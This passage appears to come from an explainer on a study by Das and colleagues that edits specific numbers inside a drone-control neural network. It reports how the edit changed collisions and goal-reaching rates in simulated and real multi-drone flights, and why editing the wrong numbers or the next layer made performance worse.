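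Das and colleagues tested this in 2,600 simulated flights, each with eight drones and at least one collision when the network was unedited. The edit reduced total collisions from 5,623 to 583. Choosing only flights that had gone wrong could exaggerate the benefit, since almost any change might avoid a particular crash. But the improvement persisted when Das and colleagues added random noise to the simulator and flew each set-up ten times with and without the edit. They also showed the edit working on up to four real drones.

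The share of drones that reached their goals without a collision rose only from 58% to 64%. If each collision involved at most two of the 20,800 simulated drones, collisions can explain only a small part of the remaining failures, so most of the other drones must have failed to reach their goals.

The results depended heavily on which numbers were edited. When Das and colleagues replaced all 30 numbers, including those for the drone's own motion, collisions rose to 67,951. The drones could no longer fly properly because the edit had changed the information they used to control themselves. Editing the next layer, where the network had already mixed the three kinds of information, was even worse. Knowing where each kind of information was located helped here because the editors could tell which numbers to leave unchanged.
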